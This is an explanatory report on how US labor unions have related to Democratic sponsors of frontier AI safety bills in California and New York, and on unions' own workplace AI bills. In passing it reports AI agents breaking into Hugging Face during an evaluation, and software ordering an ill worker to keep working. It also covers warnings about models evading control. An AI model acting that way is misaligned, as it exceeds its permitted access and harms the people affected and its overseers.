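# Labor unions and the Democratic sponsors of frontier AI safety bills

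## The bills, the unions and the forms that support takes

A frontier AI safety bill requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm, such as writing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Between 2024 and 2026, Democratic legislators got three such bills through their legislatures: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and the RAISE Act in New York. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, carried both California bills. Alex Bores, an Assembly member from Manhattan, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, carried the RAISE Act.

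Some labor unions backed these bills. Many put more work into their own bills on AI in the workplace. When Wiener and Bores ran for Congress in 2026, unions had to choose whether to support them. It is hard to judge how far labor was an ally without knowing what the bills required, who speaks for labor, and what a union gives up when it supports a bill or candidate.

### Three safety bills

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with expensive modifications of such models. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for dangers. Before release, it had to assess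 whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them;
- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

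If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. For violations that led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent public threat, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could reach $10 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers, including people who worked for the developer's contractors.

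The state Senate had approved an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the final bill on September 29, 2024.

Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on the recommendations it published in June 2025. The same committee's analysis of the new bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

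The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful oversight, or a model evading control. The companies must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate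 authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 lets each company decide what goes into its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its own published promises. The law sets no safety standard and does not ban the release of a dangerous model. An Assembly committee had approved a stricter version by 10 votes to 0. To meet objections, Wiener then dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The removal of contractors matters most to labor. The new protections now cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, though other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

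The RAISE Act was also narrowed, but later and more abruptly. An early print from the New York State Senate included annual audits and a whistleblower section that covered contractors. Both were gone when the legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025. The passed version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or the model's own criminal conduct. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

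Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, objected to the bill. She reportedly threatened to replace its whole text with California's law or else veto it, and Bores negotiated a compromise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass changes to it, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

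The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the 2025 article with a text that closely follows California's SB 53. It removes the ban on deployment and lowers the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Some provisions still go further than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, with the large developers paying its costs. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A union that backed the RAISE Act in June 2025 was therefore backing a much stricter bill than the one New York will enforce.

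### Whom each kind of bill binds

Safety bills are unusual among state AI bills. Most of the others deal with matters such as bias and discrimination, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) notes. The simplest way to tell the types apart is by who has to comply.

A frontier AI safety bill binds a handful of model developers, while a workplace AI bill binds a great many employers. A workplace AI bill usually regulates algorithmic management, meaning software that schedules, monitors, scores, disciplines or dismisses workers. California's bills call such software an automated decision system (ADS) if it makes or assists decisions about people. Some workplace AI bills are job-protection bills, which limit an employer's freedom to replace workers with AI or require employers to give notice when AI is the reason for layoffs.

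Digital replica bills apply to another group, the studios, advertisers and others who might use AI to imitate a performer's voice or likeness without consent. Pillsbury (2024) reported that Newsom signed a measure on "AI-generated celebrity clones" while SB 1047 was still awaiting his decision. The New York Law Journal (2025) described two related measures that Hochul approved in the same month she signed the RAISE Act, one against using AI fakes in advertising without consumers' knowledge and the other against using dead people's names and likenesses to sell products.

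The arguments for these bills overlap more than their texts do. Gounardes promoted the RAISE Act in a New York State Senate release that quoted an international scientific report listing "large-scale labour market impacts" among the risks of near-future AI. Neither version of the act deals with labor markets. Lawful mass layoffs would not count as a critical harm under the 2025 text or a catastrophic risk under the 2026 text.

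### One dismissal, two laws

Suppose a warehouse operator in California buys software from a small vendor to track its pickers, the workers who collect items for each order. The vendor built the software on a frontier model that a large AI company trained. The software scores one picker as too slow for three weeks in a row and generates a dismissal letter, which the operator sends. She was slow because the operator had moved her to an aisle of heavy goods.

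Under SB 53, the AI company must have published its framework and a transparency report for the model that lists its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If the company's terms forbid automated firing, the picker could read about that in the report, but the law doesn't require the company to forbid it. The dismissal doesn't trigger an incident report, because nobody died, no property was lost and the model did not escape anyone's control. The vendor has no duties under SB 53 if it only connects to the model and has trained nothing itself. The picker cannot sue the AI company under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties and the whistleblower provisions protect the developer's own risk staff.

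A workplace law like SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, or its 2026 successor, SB 947, would focus on the warehouse operator. The questions would be whether the operator told workers about the system, whether a person reviewed the output before the firing, and whether the picker can find out what data counted against her. A human reviewer with access to the shift records would have a fair chance of noticing the heavy aisle. The AI company couldn't notice it, because it has never seen those records and probably doesn't know the warehouse exists.

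If the same model could give expert help to someone making a biological weapon, the warehouse operator couldn't test for that, and a rule about human review of dismissals wouldn't stop it. Only the developer can examine the model before release and add safeguards. So a safety law, however strict, gives a union's warehouse members no direct protection at work, and the union needs some other reason to support it.

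### Who speaks for labor

American unions are organized in levels. A worker usually belongs to a local, which covers one employer, a trade or a district. The local belongs to a national union such as the Teamsters or the Service Employees International Union. Most national unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation that lobbies and campaigns but does not bargain with employers. The AFL-CIO charters a federation in each state, which locals join and pay dues to. California's is the California Federation of Labor Unions, and New York's is the New York State AFL-CIO.

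Each layer has its own officers, lobbyists and political money, and the national AFL-CIO cannot order a member union to support a bill, so disagreement is common. In 2024 the national Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO, declined to endorse anyone for president, while several of the union's regional councils endorsed Kamala Harris. The layers also answer to different members. An electricians' local may get years of work from building data centers, while a performers' union worries about voice cloning and a warehouse local about quotas. A state federation has to hold all of these together, so it may stay silent on a bill that divides them without opposing it.

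The phrase "labor supports the bill" is nearly useless without the names of the organizations. In its summary of who backed SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "labor" alongside civil society, AI safety groups and the AI company Anthropic. "Labor" could mean a single local or a federation that represents more than two million workers.

### What support costs

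Unions have limited staff and limited favors to call in, and there are many AI bills. California's legislature sent Newsom 38 in 2024 alone, by Pillsbury's count. The staff time and favors a union uses to support a bill are therefore a rough guide to how much it cares about that bill.

Signing a letter is the easiest form of support. Somebody else has usually drafted it and the union only adds its name, although SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, wrote its own letter to Newsom about SB 1047. Letters can also fail without much consequence for the signers. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter in which a group of New York parents urged Hochul to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. A week later she signed it, having already agreed on the rewrite.

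Registering support exposes a union a little more. In California, an organization files its position with the legislature, and committee staff list it in the official bill analysis, where employers and the governor's office can look it up. These lists can be out of date when a bill has just been amended. In the September 2025 analysis of SB 53, committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. New York's bill memos have no comparable list, so anyone tracing a union's position there has to rely on letters, memoranda and press statements.

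Testimony takes a person's time and publicly associates that person with the position, but the time required varies a lot. At a state Senate hearing on SB 1047, which CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) transcribes, two main witnesses in favor got two minutes each. The vice chair then invited "me too" testimony, in which people state only their name, organization and position. Three people did so for the bill. No union spoke at either stage. A "me too" takes a union barely more effort than registering support if its lobbyist is already in the building.

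Acting as a sponsoring organization is a larger commitment than other forms of support. The group formally proposes the bill and can expect to spend months finding witnesses, counting votes and negotiating amendments. No union was a sponsoring organization for SB 1047 or SB 53. The three for SB 1047 were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. SB 53 had the same ones, except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

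The word "sponsor" means different things in Sacramento and Albany. In Sacramento, the legislator who carries a bill is its author and the outside group backing it is its sponsor, which is why Wiener could introduce his witnesses as "our sponsors". In Albany, the legislators are the sponsors, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) uses the word for Gounardes and Bores. Below, "sponsor" means the legislator, and "sponsoring organization" means the outside group.

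Endorsing a candidate and spending on the election usually requires the most sacrifice from a union. It uses members' money and volunteers' time, and it can antagonize the winner if the union's candidate loses. In races for Congress, federal law bars unions from giving dues money to candidates, so direct donations have to come from a separate fund of voluntary contributions, normally with a limit of $5,000 per candidate per election. A union may spend without limit on its own advertising if it does not coordinate with the campaign. An endorsement without spending can require little sacrifice, particularly if the candidate is already ahead. An endorsement also reflects the union's view of a candidate's whole career, in which AI may have played a small part compared with wages or housing.

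| Bill | Sponsor | Final passage | Governor's action | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Wiener | August 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoed it, September 29, 2024 | Never |
| SB 53 (California) | Wiener | September 2025 | Newsom signed it, September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), original text | Bores and Gounardes | June 12, 2025 | Hochul signed it, December 19, 2025 | Never in this form |
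| RAISE Act, amended text | Bores and Gounardes | Early 2026 | Hochul signed it, March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

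## The case that unions and safety sponsors are natural allies

People who favor an alliance give unions four reasons to back a safety law, even one that would not have helped the dismissed warehouse picker. Unions and safety sponsors both want to impose legal duties on companies that would prefer to make voluntary commitments. They face the same industry lobby. Both want employees to be able to report danger without losing their jobs, and both need states to stay free to pass laws while Congress passes none.

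*The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, a 2026 Common Dreams piece by a veteran of antiwar and antiracist campaigns, makes the most direct appeal to unions. It calls on unions, climate groups and peace groups to make democratic control of advanced AI a central demand, partly because AI gives corporations new power over workers, but mainly because systems more capable than people could make "every other victory impossible to sustain". A union's hard-won contract clause against surveillance, for example, would be worth little if a disaster destroyed the employer, the city or far more.

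Unions appeal to safety advocates partly because of their size. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest against AI companies where the whole crowd could have fit into a couple of subway cars. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) alone has 1.8 million members, according to Sparks (2026), a reporter for Education Week.

### Binding rules instead of promises

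Unions and safety advocates make very similar arguments against letting AI companies oversee themselves. After AFT president Randi Weingarten attended a Senate forum on AI in 2023, the AFT called on Congress to act and not leave oversight to the companies that had created the technology. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Alex Bores and 20 organizations told Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for mandatory standards written by the government and for compulsory independent audits.

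The laws the sponsors got passed are weaker than this language suggests. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, an opinion piece for City & State, Bores and Gounardes recommended the RAISE Act because it "holds companies to their own commitments". SB 53 works in much the same way. This is like a labor contract that the employer drafts alone and is penalized for ignoring, which is still better than an unenforceable promise. In their own bills, however, unions ask for rules such as a ban on software firing anyone on its own, which applies whatever the employer publishes.

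SB 53 also has gaps in coverage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that the California law did not apply because the incident happened in an evaluation phase designed to bring out bad behavior.

Wiener's SB 1047 and Bores's original RAISE Act would both have banned the release of dangerous models, but neither state's governor accepted the ban. The claim that unions and sponsors both want binding rules therefore describes what Wiener and Bores set out to pass better than it describes the laws now in force.

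### The same lobby

Hindustan Times partly blames Leading the Future for the modest penalties in the California and New York laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections, and its supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Unions also face opposition from the tech industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* reported in August 2025 that tech companies and employers were resisting bills like California state senator Jerry McNerney's bill on automated firing and discipline. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech industry group, accused the AFL-CIO of a "Luddite-inspired campaign".

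But unions and safety sponsors share only some of their opponents. McNerney's bill would have bound hospitals, retailers and warehouse operators, and most of them have no reason to spend money fighting SB 53. Some of the AI industry also supports safety legislation. Anthropic supported SB 53 and backs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but neither commits it to a union's position on layoffs.

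Safety advocates seem to have published little about the drawbacks of courting unions, but remarks by Brad Carson, Public First Action's co-founder, suggest one. He argues that supporters of federal regulation may have to compromise to win votes from both parties. He considers it an open question whether bills should cover only existential risks, such as help with biological weapons, or also matters like liability and children's use of chatbots. His examples don't include employers' use of AI. An advocate who chose the narrow option would have to keep union demands out of the bill, because each one adds opponents. Atkinson's Luddite charge would also be harder to rebut if unions had helped write a safety bill.

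Some unions don't see the AI industry as an opponent. In *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, Hsu (2026) reported for NPR that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its 900,000 members to press elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centers. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator at the union, told her that its contracts extend years into the future and that members will be upgrading the equipment for years after that. For these electricians, the AI companies are customers. A safety law that only requires published frameworks would hardly affect them, but one that slowed the training of larger models might well reduce their work.

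### Whistleblowers

Bores and Gounardes also promised that the RAISE Act would protect "whistleblowers who sound the alarm about dangerous development". Unions have their own reasons to care about this, because workers often notice a hazard before managers do and are easy to punish for mentioning it. National Nurses United held rallies against hospital software that calculated how many hours of nursing a patient needed, because experienced nurses could see things it missed. An AI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe is in a similar position, with knowledge outsiders lack and an employer who may not welcome it.

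SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a small group of risk staff, few of whom are likely to belong to a union, and the RAISE Act passed without its whistleblower section. Neither law protects a nurse who complains about staffing software. Safety groups have not always treated whistleblower protections as essential, either. In their September 2026 letter, the 20 organizations listed them among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", outside the minimum they asked for. So far, unions and sponsors share the principle, but the statutes give union members very little.

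### Keeping states free to legislate

The clearest shared interest is in stopping federal preemption, meaning a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws. In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee's part of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The AFL-CIO and 32 national labor organizations wrote to senators asking them to remove it, according to the New York City Central Labor Council's notice *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*. A release with the same title from the AFL-CIO's transportation department (TTD) lists 29 organizations besides the AFL-CIO. The other three may have signed later.

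The unions asked senators to strike the provision and let states keep making and enforcing their own AI laws. They wrote that since Congress had failed to regulate AI, states "remain our last line of defense".

The signers argued from workers' rights and everyday harms. Their list of dangers included surveillance, algorithmic firing, automated manipulation of prices and wages, deepfakes, disinformation and "dangerous experimentation with AI-enabled automation systems". That last phrase comes closest to frontier risk, but because so many of the signers were transport and industrial unions, it more likely refers to technologies such as driverless vehicles. The list does not include weapons of mass destruction or models that escape human control. The TTD release mentions "AI safety measures", but its examples are worker protections, mental health protections and consumer data guidelines.

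The letter helped the safety sponsors all the same. A ban on state AI laws would have threatened the RAISE Act and SB 53, which governors had not yet signed. A union didn't have to believe in catastrophic risk to defend a state's right to legislate against it. This is probably why so many different unions could sign, including the nurses, the screen actors, the mineworkers and the NFL players. The IBEW also signed, though it seems very unlikely to join a campaign to restrain the companies whose data centers its members build.

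On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Unions can claim only some of the credit, since many Republican governors and a large bipartisan group of state attorneys general had objected too.

Labor responded by preparing more state laws. The AFL-CIO set up a task force on AI with Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, as co-chair. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes her on the "urgency" of getting other states ready after the moratorium failed. The task force planned model bills for those states to copy, all about AI's effects on workers. Gonzalez compared AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, which unions blame for sending factory jobs to Mexico, and this suggests that the danger she had in mind was job losses.

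The threat of preemption soon returned. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then pressed Congress for a federal framework. In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had signaled openness to a framework, and that it would most likely be attached to the annual defense bill at the end of the year. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was among those who pushed back. On November 23, 2026, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) still argued that states have a political opening, and a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts.

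In the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the safety coalition took the same position on state powers as the unions had a year earlier. It wanted a federal floor that states could build on, and it warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. None of the coalition's 20 organizations was a union. Perhaps no union was asked, but this suggests that the coalition and the unions were running separate campaigns in parallel. In 2026, labor contributed largely by pushing for the kind of state laws that a federal ban would erase.

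Unions and safety sponsors both dislike preemption, but a carefully drafted bill could still split them. A blanket ban like the one of 2025 keeps them together because it threatens both. If Congress overrode state laws on frontier models but left employment law alone, Wiener and Bores would lose their laws, while unions would keep every workplace protection they had won. If Congress instead required audits of frontier models in exchange for barring states from regulating AI in any other way, a safety advocate might be tempted, because a federal audit would reach every developer in the country. Unions would lose their state workplace laws and get nothing for their members.

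### The teachers' union and catastrophic risk

A union that came to fear an AI catastrophe for its own reasons would be a more reliable ally for the safety sponsors than one that only shares an opponent with them. The AFT has come closest to being such a union.

The change was recent. When Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer released his AI framework in 2024, Weingarten welcomed it in an AFT statement that stressed deepfakes and workers' rights. In 2025 the union launched an academy to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 she was warier, and in a speech at the National Press Club she called for wide rollbacks of classroom technology and restrictions on AI tools for students, as Sparks reported. But she was "not calling for a total ban on AI", according to the AFT release, and her proposals concerned schools and children.

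Incidents with AI agents followed over the summer. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 15, Weingarten appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, organized the event. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called there for a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running.

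Five days later Weingarten published a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She mainly called on officials to act now to make safety as important as innovation. She also wrote that warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or even extinguish humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* highlighted that line for its labor law readers. It would have been out of place in the June 2025 letter, which the AFT had also signed.

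She set out specific measures on December 1. Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, called for:

- an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards exist;
- a prohibition on recursive self-improvement, which she defines as AI systems independently modifying and improving their own capabilities in ways that could outrun human control;
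- enforceable public standards, with independent oversight, in place of voluntary assurances from companies.

This goes well beyond anything Wiener or Bores got into law. The closest match is the deployment ban that Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act. But her demands for public standards and independent checks are close to those in the letter Bores had signed in September.

Weingarten continued to defend her members' economic interests. On the day of the Pro-Human Assembly, the AFT asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the financial risks of the AI industry's debts. In December she described those risks as a threat to members' retirement security. A teacher whose pension is invested in the stock market has a stake in the AI boom even if software never replaces her.

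Safety sponsors have reason to be cautious about how much a union president's statement is worth. The union gives up little by making it, and the AFT still works with the companies it wants to restrain. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the union for signing its safety standard for schools with Microsoft, which funds the union's academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the funding is real. Weingarten answers that the standard makes companies accept binding, independently certified commitments before they enter classrooms, and that she is willing to work with firms that accept real safeguards. The standard covers student data, safety and accountability in schools, which is very different from testing whether a model could help build a weapon.

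### Whether other unions have followed

There is little sign that they have. The Pro-Human Assembly's organizers had scheduled AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler to speak as well, so the federation was at least willing to associate with the cause. But *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden, reported that in October 2026, ahead of the midterm elections, she was still describing AI as the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time. In June, Fortune's headline for *Can unions power the AI economy?* (Brady, 2026) had summed up labor's pitch to business as "We're your AI advantage". Shuler says unions are not against technology but "anti-greed". *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reported in August that leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from their members, so the AFL-CIO's tone could still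 change.

The federation's poll of 1,200 workers supports the same conclusion. Hsu reports that 95% wanted people rather than AI to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. These figures show strong support for workplace rules, but not whether the same workers would want their dues spent on preventing a cyberattack or a pandemic.

Other unions do argue for public safety, usually where protecting the public also protects jobs. The nurses say hospital software endangers patients. The Teamsters in Massachusetts say driverless cars endanger the public, and they back a bill to require a human safety operator in each one. In both disputes, protecting the public means keeping a worker in place. A frontier safety bill doesn't protect jobs in this way, since a developer can test its models thoroughly and still sell them to employers who want fewer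 staff.

Union leaders gathered in San Francisco just before Labor Day 2026, a year after Wiener passed California's frontier safety law, the first in the country. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* reports that they wanted Newsom to sign nine bills, all about AI in the workplace.

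## The case for putting workplace protections first

The workplace bills that union leaders wanted Newsom to sign in September 2026 came from a campaign he had already set back once with a veto. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO make similar arguments for the campaign. They argue that AI is already harming workers, that many of those workers pay union dues, and that unions can enforce rules at work in ways they can't against a model developer. A union can accept these arguments and still believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. But it has to decide what its lobbyists will do this year, and its members are more likely to notice a workplace bill than one about catastrophic risk.

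### "A right now issue"

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler made this case at the National Press Club on April 28, 2026. She said AI "is a right now issue", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People of Our Lifetime'* (2026). She described systems that track workers' movements and penalize time away from a task. She said that in one case, an AI system told a worker who felt ill to keep working or risk dismissal, and the worker died. The article doesn't name the worker or the employer, so the story is hard to check.

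Other parts of the speech were more about possible future harm from AI than present harm. Shuler noted that 5,070 people died at work in 2024, but that number covers every kind of workplace death, and she claimed only that AI could make things worse. For job losses, she cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years. A union that lobbies because of that forecast is also preparing for harm that mostly hasn't happened yet.

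The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), the official analysis of a workplace bill, gives firmer examples. An error in an employer's data led its software to dismiss a California software developer and lock him out of his office and workstation without anyone stepping in. The employer eventually fixed the mistake, but he lost three weeks' pay. The analysis also cites a 2024 national survey in which 40% of workers reported some form of automated task management. The rate was 63% among Black workers and 35% among white workers. SB 53, by contrast, deals with disasters on a scale that AI has not yet caused.

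The Teamsters can also point to accidents, such as one in January 2026 when a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Teamsters California then pushed to have Waymo's operating license suspended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*.

Shuler also used the AFL-CIO's poll of 1,200 workers. Nearly all of them wanted humans to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. About half said their employers already used AI, but only 7% said their employer had disclosed AI monitoring. That gap helps lobbyists because it suggests that employers won't give notice unless a law requires it. It doesn't show how many employers were monitoring workers in secret, since some of the other 93% may work in places that don't use AI monitoring.

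The AFL-CIO commissioned the research and had an obvious interest in the answers. Its May release, *New Polling*, credits the polling firm David Binder Research and also mentions focus groups and surveys by Data for Progress. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents, while People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* gives 1,164 registered voters, with extra union members added to the sample. The two figures may come from different parts of the same project.

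The finding on human decisions is probably broadly right, since few people would say they want a machine to decide whether they are fired. The AFL-CIO's claim that workers "overwhelmingly trust unions" over either party calls for more caution. People's World reports that 38% of voters rated unions positively on AI and jobs, and 12% negatively. That is a good rating for an American institution, but about half of voters had no strong view.

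Unions also prefer workplace rules because they can enforce them. If a contract forbids automated firing and an employer fires a worker that way, the worker can file a grievance. A union representative takes it to management, and an arbitrator can order the employer to give the job back. The evidence is usually in the employer's records. SB 53 gives unions no such role, and most of the relevant facts are inside a few AI companies.

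Most private-sector workers have no union, so they need a law that the state enforces. The AFL-CIO has pursued both contracts and state laws, and on October 15, 2025, it launched a Workers First Initiative on AI. SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* lists limits on surveillance, protection against unjust layoffs, and human oversight of employment decisions among the initiative's aims. Two days before the launch, Newsom had vetoed the bill that would have made some of these protections California law.

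### SB 7, step by step

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), is easiest to follow through the case of a warehouse picker whom tracking software rated too slow because she was working in an aisle of heavy goods.

The warehouse operator would have had to tell her about the software in writing at least 30 days before first using it. The notice would have had to cover the kinds of decisions the software might affect, the data it would use, who created it and any quota it measured. An operator that already had such software would have had until April 1, 2026, to send the notice. The operator would also have had to keep a list of all its automated decision systems and tell job applicants if it used one in hiring.

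The bill would have barred the operator from firing her solely because the software scored her as too slow. If the operator relied mainly on the score, a human reviewer would have had to look at the output and gather any other relevant information, such as her supervisor's evaluations. But the bill didn't specify what should happen if that information contradicted the score, so an operator could have learned about the heavy aisle and fired her anyway.

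The picker would have received, with the letter, a second notice that software had assisted in the decision and the name of a person to contact. She could then have asked, up to once a year, for a copy of her own data from the last 12 months that the software had mainly used.

An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of $500. A public prosecutor or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage and labor standards, could also have asked a court for an injunction and punitive damages. The picker herself could not have sued under the bill.

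Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) reports that Assembly amendments removed the duties on software vendors, workers' rights to appeal decisions and correct errors, and their right to sue. The amendments also replaced a $500 penalty for each violation with a flat $500 penalty. The analysis still quotes the federation praising the appeals process and employers objecting to lawsuits, though the Assembly had removed both provisions.

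The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 17 on September 11, 2025, and the Senate passed it 28 to 9 the next day, with Wiener voting in favor. Supporters included the Teamsters, nurses, teachers, firefighters and machinists. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which also included hospitals, retailers, Uber and several counties. Counties are large employers, and the bill would have applied to them too.

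In an October 3 letter to Newsom, which EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) reproduces, the federation and its allies stressed how little they were asking for. They wrote that the bill banned no technology and focused on the decisions that matter most to workers. Their examples included Amazon Flex drivers who said they had lost work because of traffic jams or locked apartment complexes, and nurses whom gig apps had cut off for missing shifts when they were sick.

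Rubin and Piercey, in *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act*, give October 13 as the date of the veto. It came two weeks after Newsom had signed SB 53. His veto message, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses prints in full, gave three reasons:

- The bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools.
- Its restrictions were too broad. His example was the rule that customer ratings could not be the only or primary input to an automated decision.
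- The California Privacy Protection Agency was about to issue regulations that would partly cover automated discipline and dismissal, and he wanted to see how well they worked first.

Newsom had a point about the notices. SB 7 counted job tasks and work schedules as employment-related decisions, so a shop that used software to draw up shifts would probably have had to notify its staff. The bill was milder on ratings than he suggested in his message, because employers could still have used them alongside other information. His third reason was an argument for waiting. He didn't object to human review of dismissals as such, and he wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about dismissals.

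The veto message therefore gave unions a fairly clear idea of what a successful second bill might look like. They also couldn't easily get the veto overridden, since that takes two-thirds of each house and the bill had fallen nine votes short of that in the Assembly.

### A warning to a likely presidential candidate

McNerney introduced the second bill, SB 947, on February 2, 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring described it as a version of SB 7 that addressed the concerns in the veto message.

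At a news conference near the Capitol that month, union leaders also warned that Newsom could hurt his presidential ambitions by failing to protect workers from AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lorena Gonzalez, the California federation's president, said Newsom could not spend his time "waiting to be done in California" and expect to avoid questions about AI and tech billionaires. She complained that everyone he invited to his AI meetings represented the industry's lobbyists.

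Shuler stood beside her with labor leaders from Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina. The guests were probably chosen deliberately, since Iowa and Nevada have often voted early in presidential nominating contests, and Georgia and North Carolina are swing states. A spokesperson for Newsom responded that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protected workers "without killing jobs or innovation".

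On September 30, Newsom signed SB 947 and three other bills that the federation had sponsored: SB 951 on layoffs, AB 1331 on bathroom surveillance and AB 1883 on emotion-reading software. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed the Teamsters as co-sponsors of all but SB 951. Shuler credited workers who had stood together against "a massive corporate lobbying campaign".

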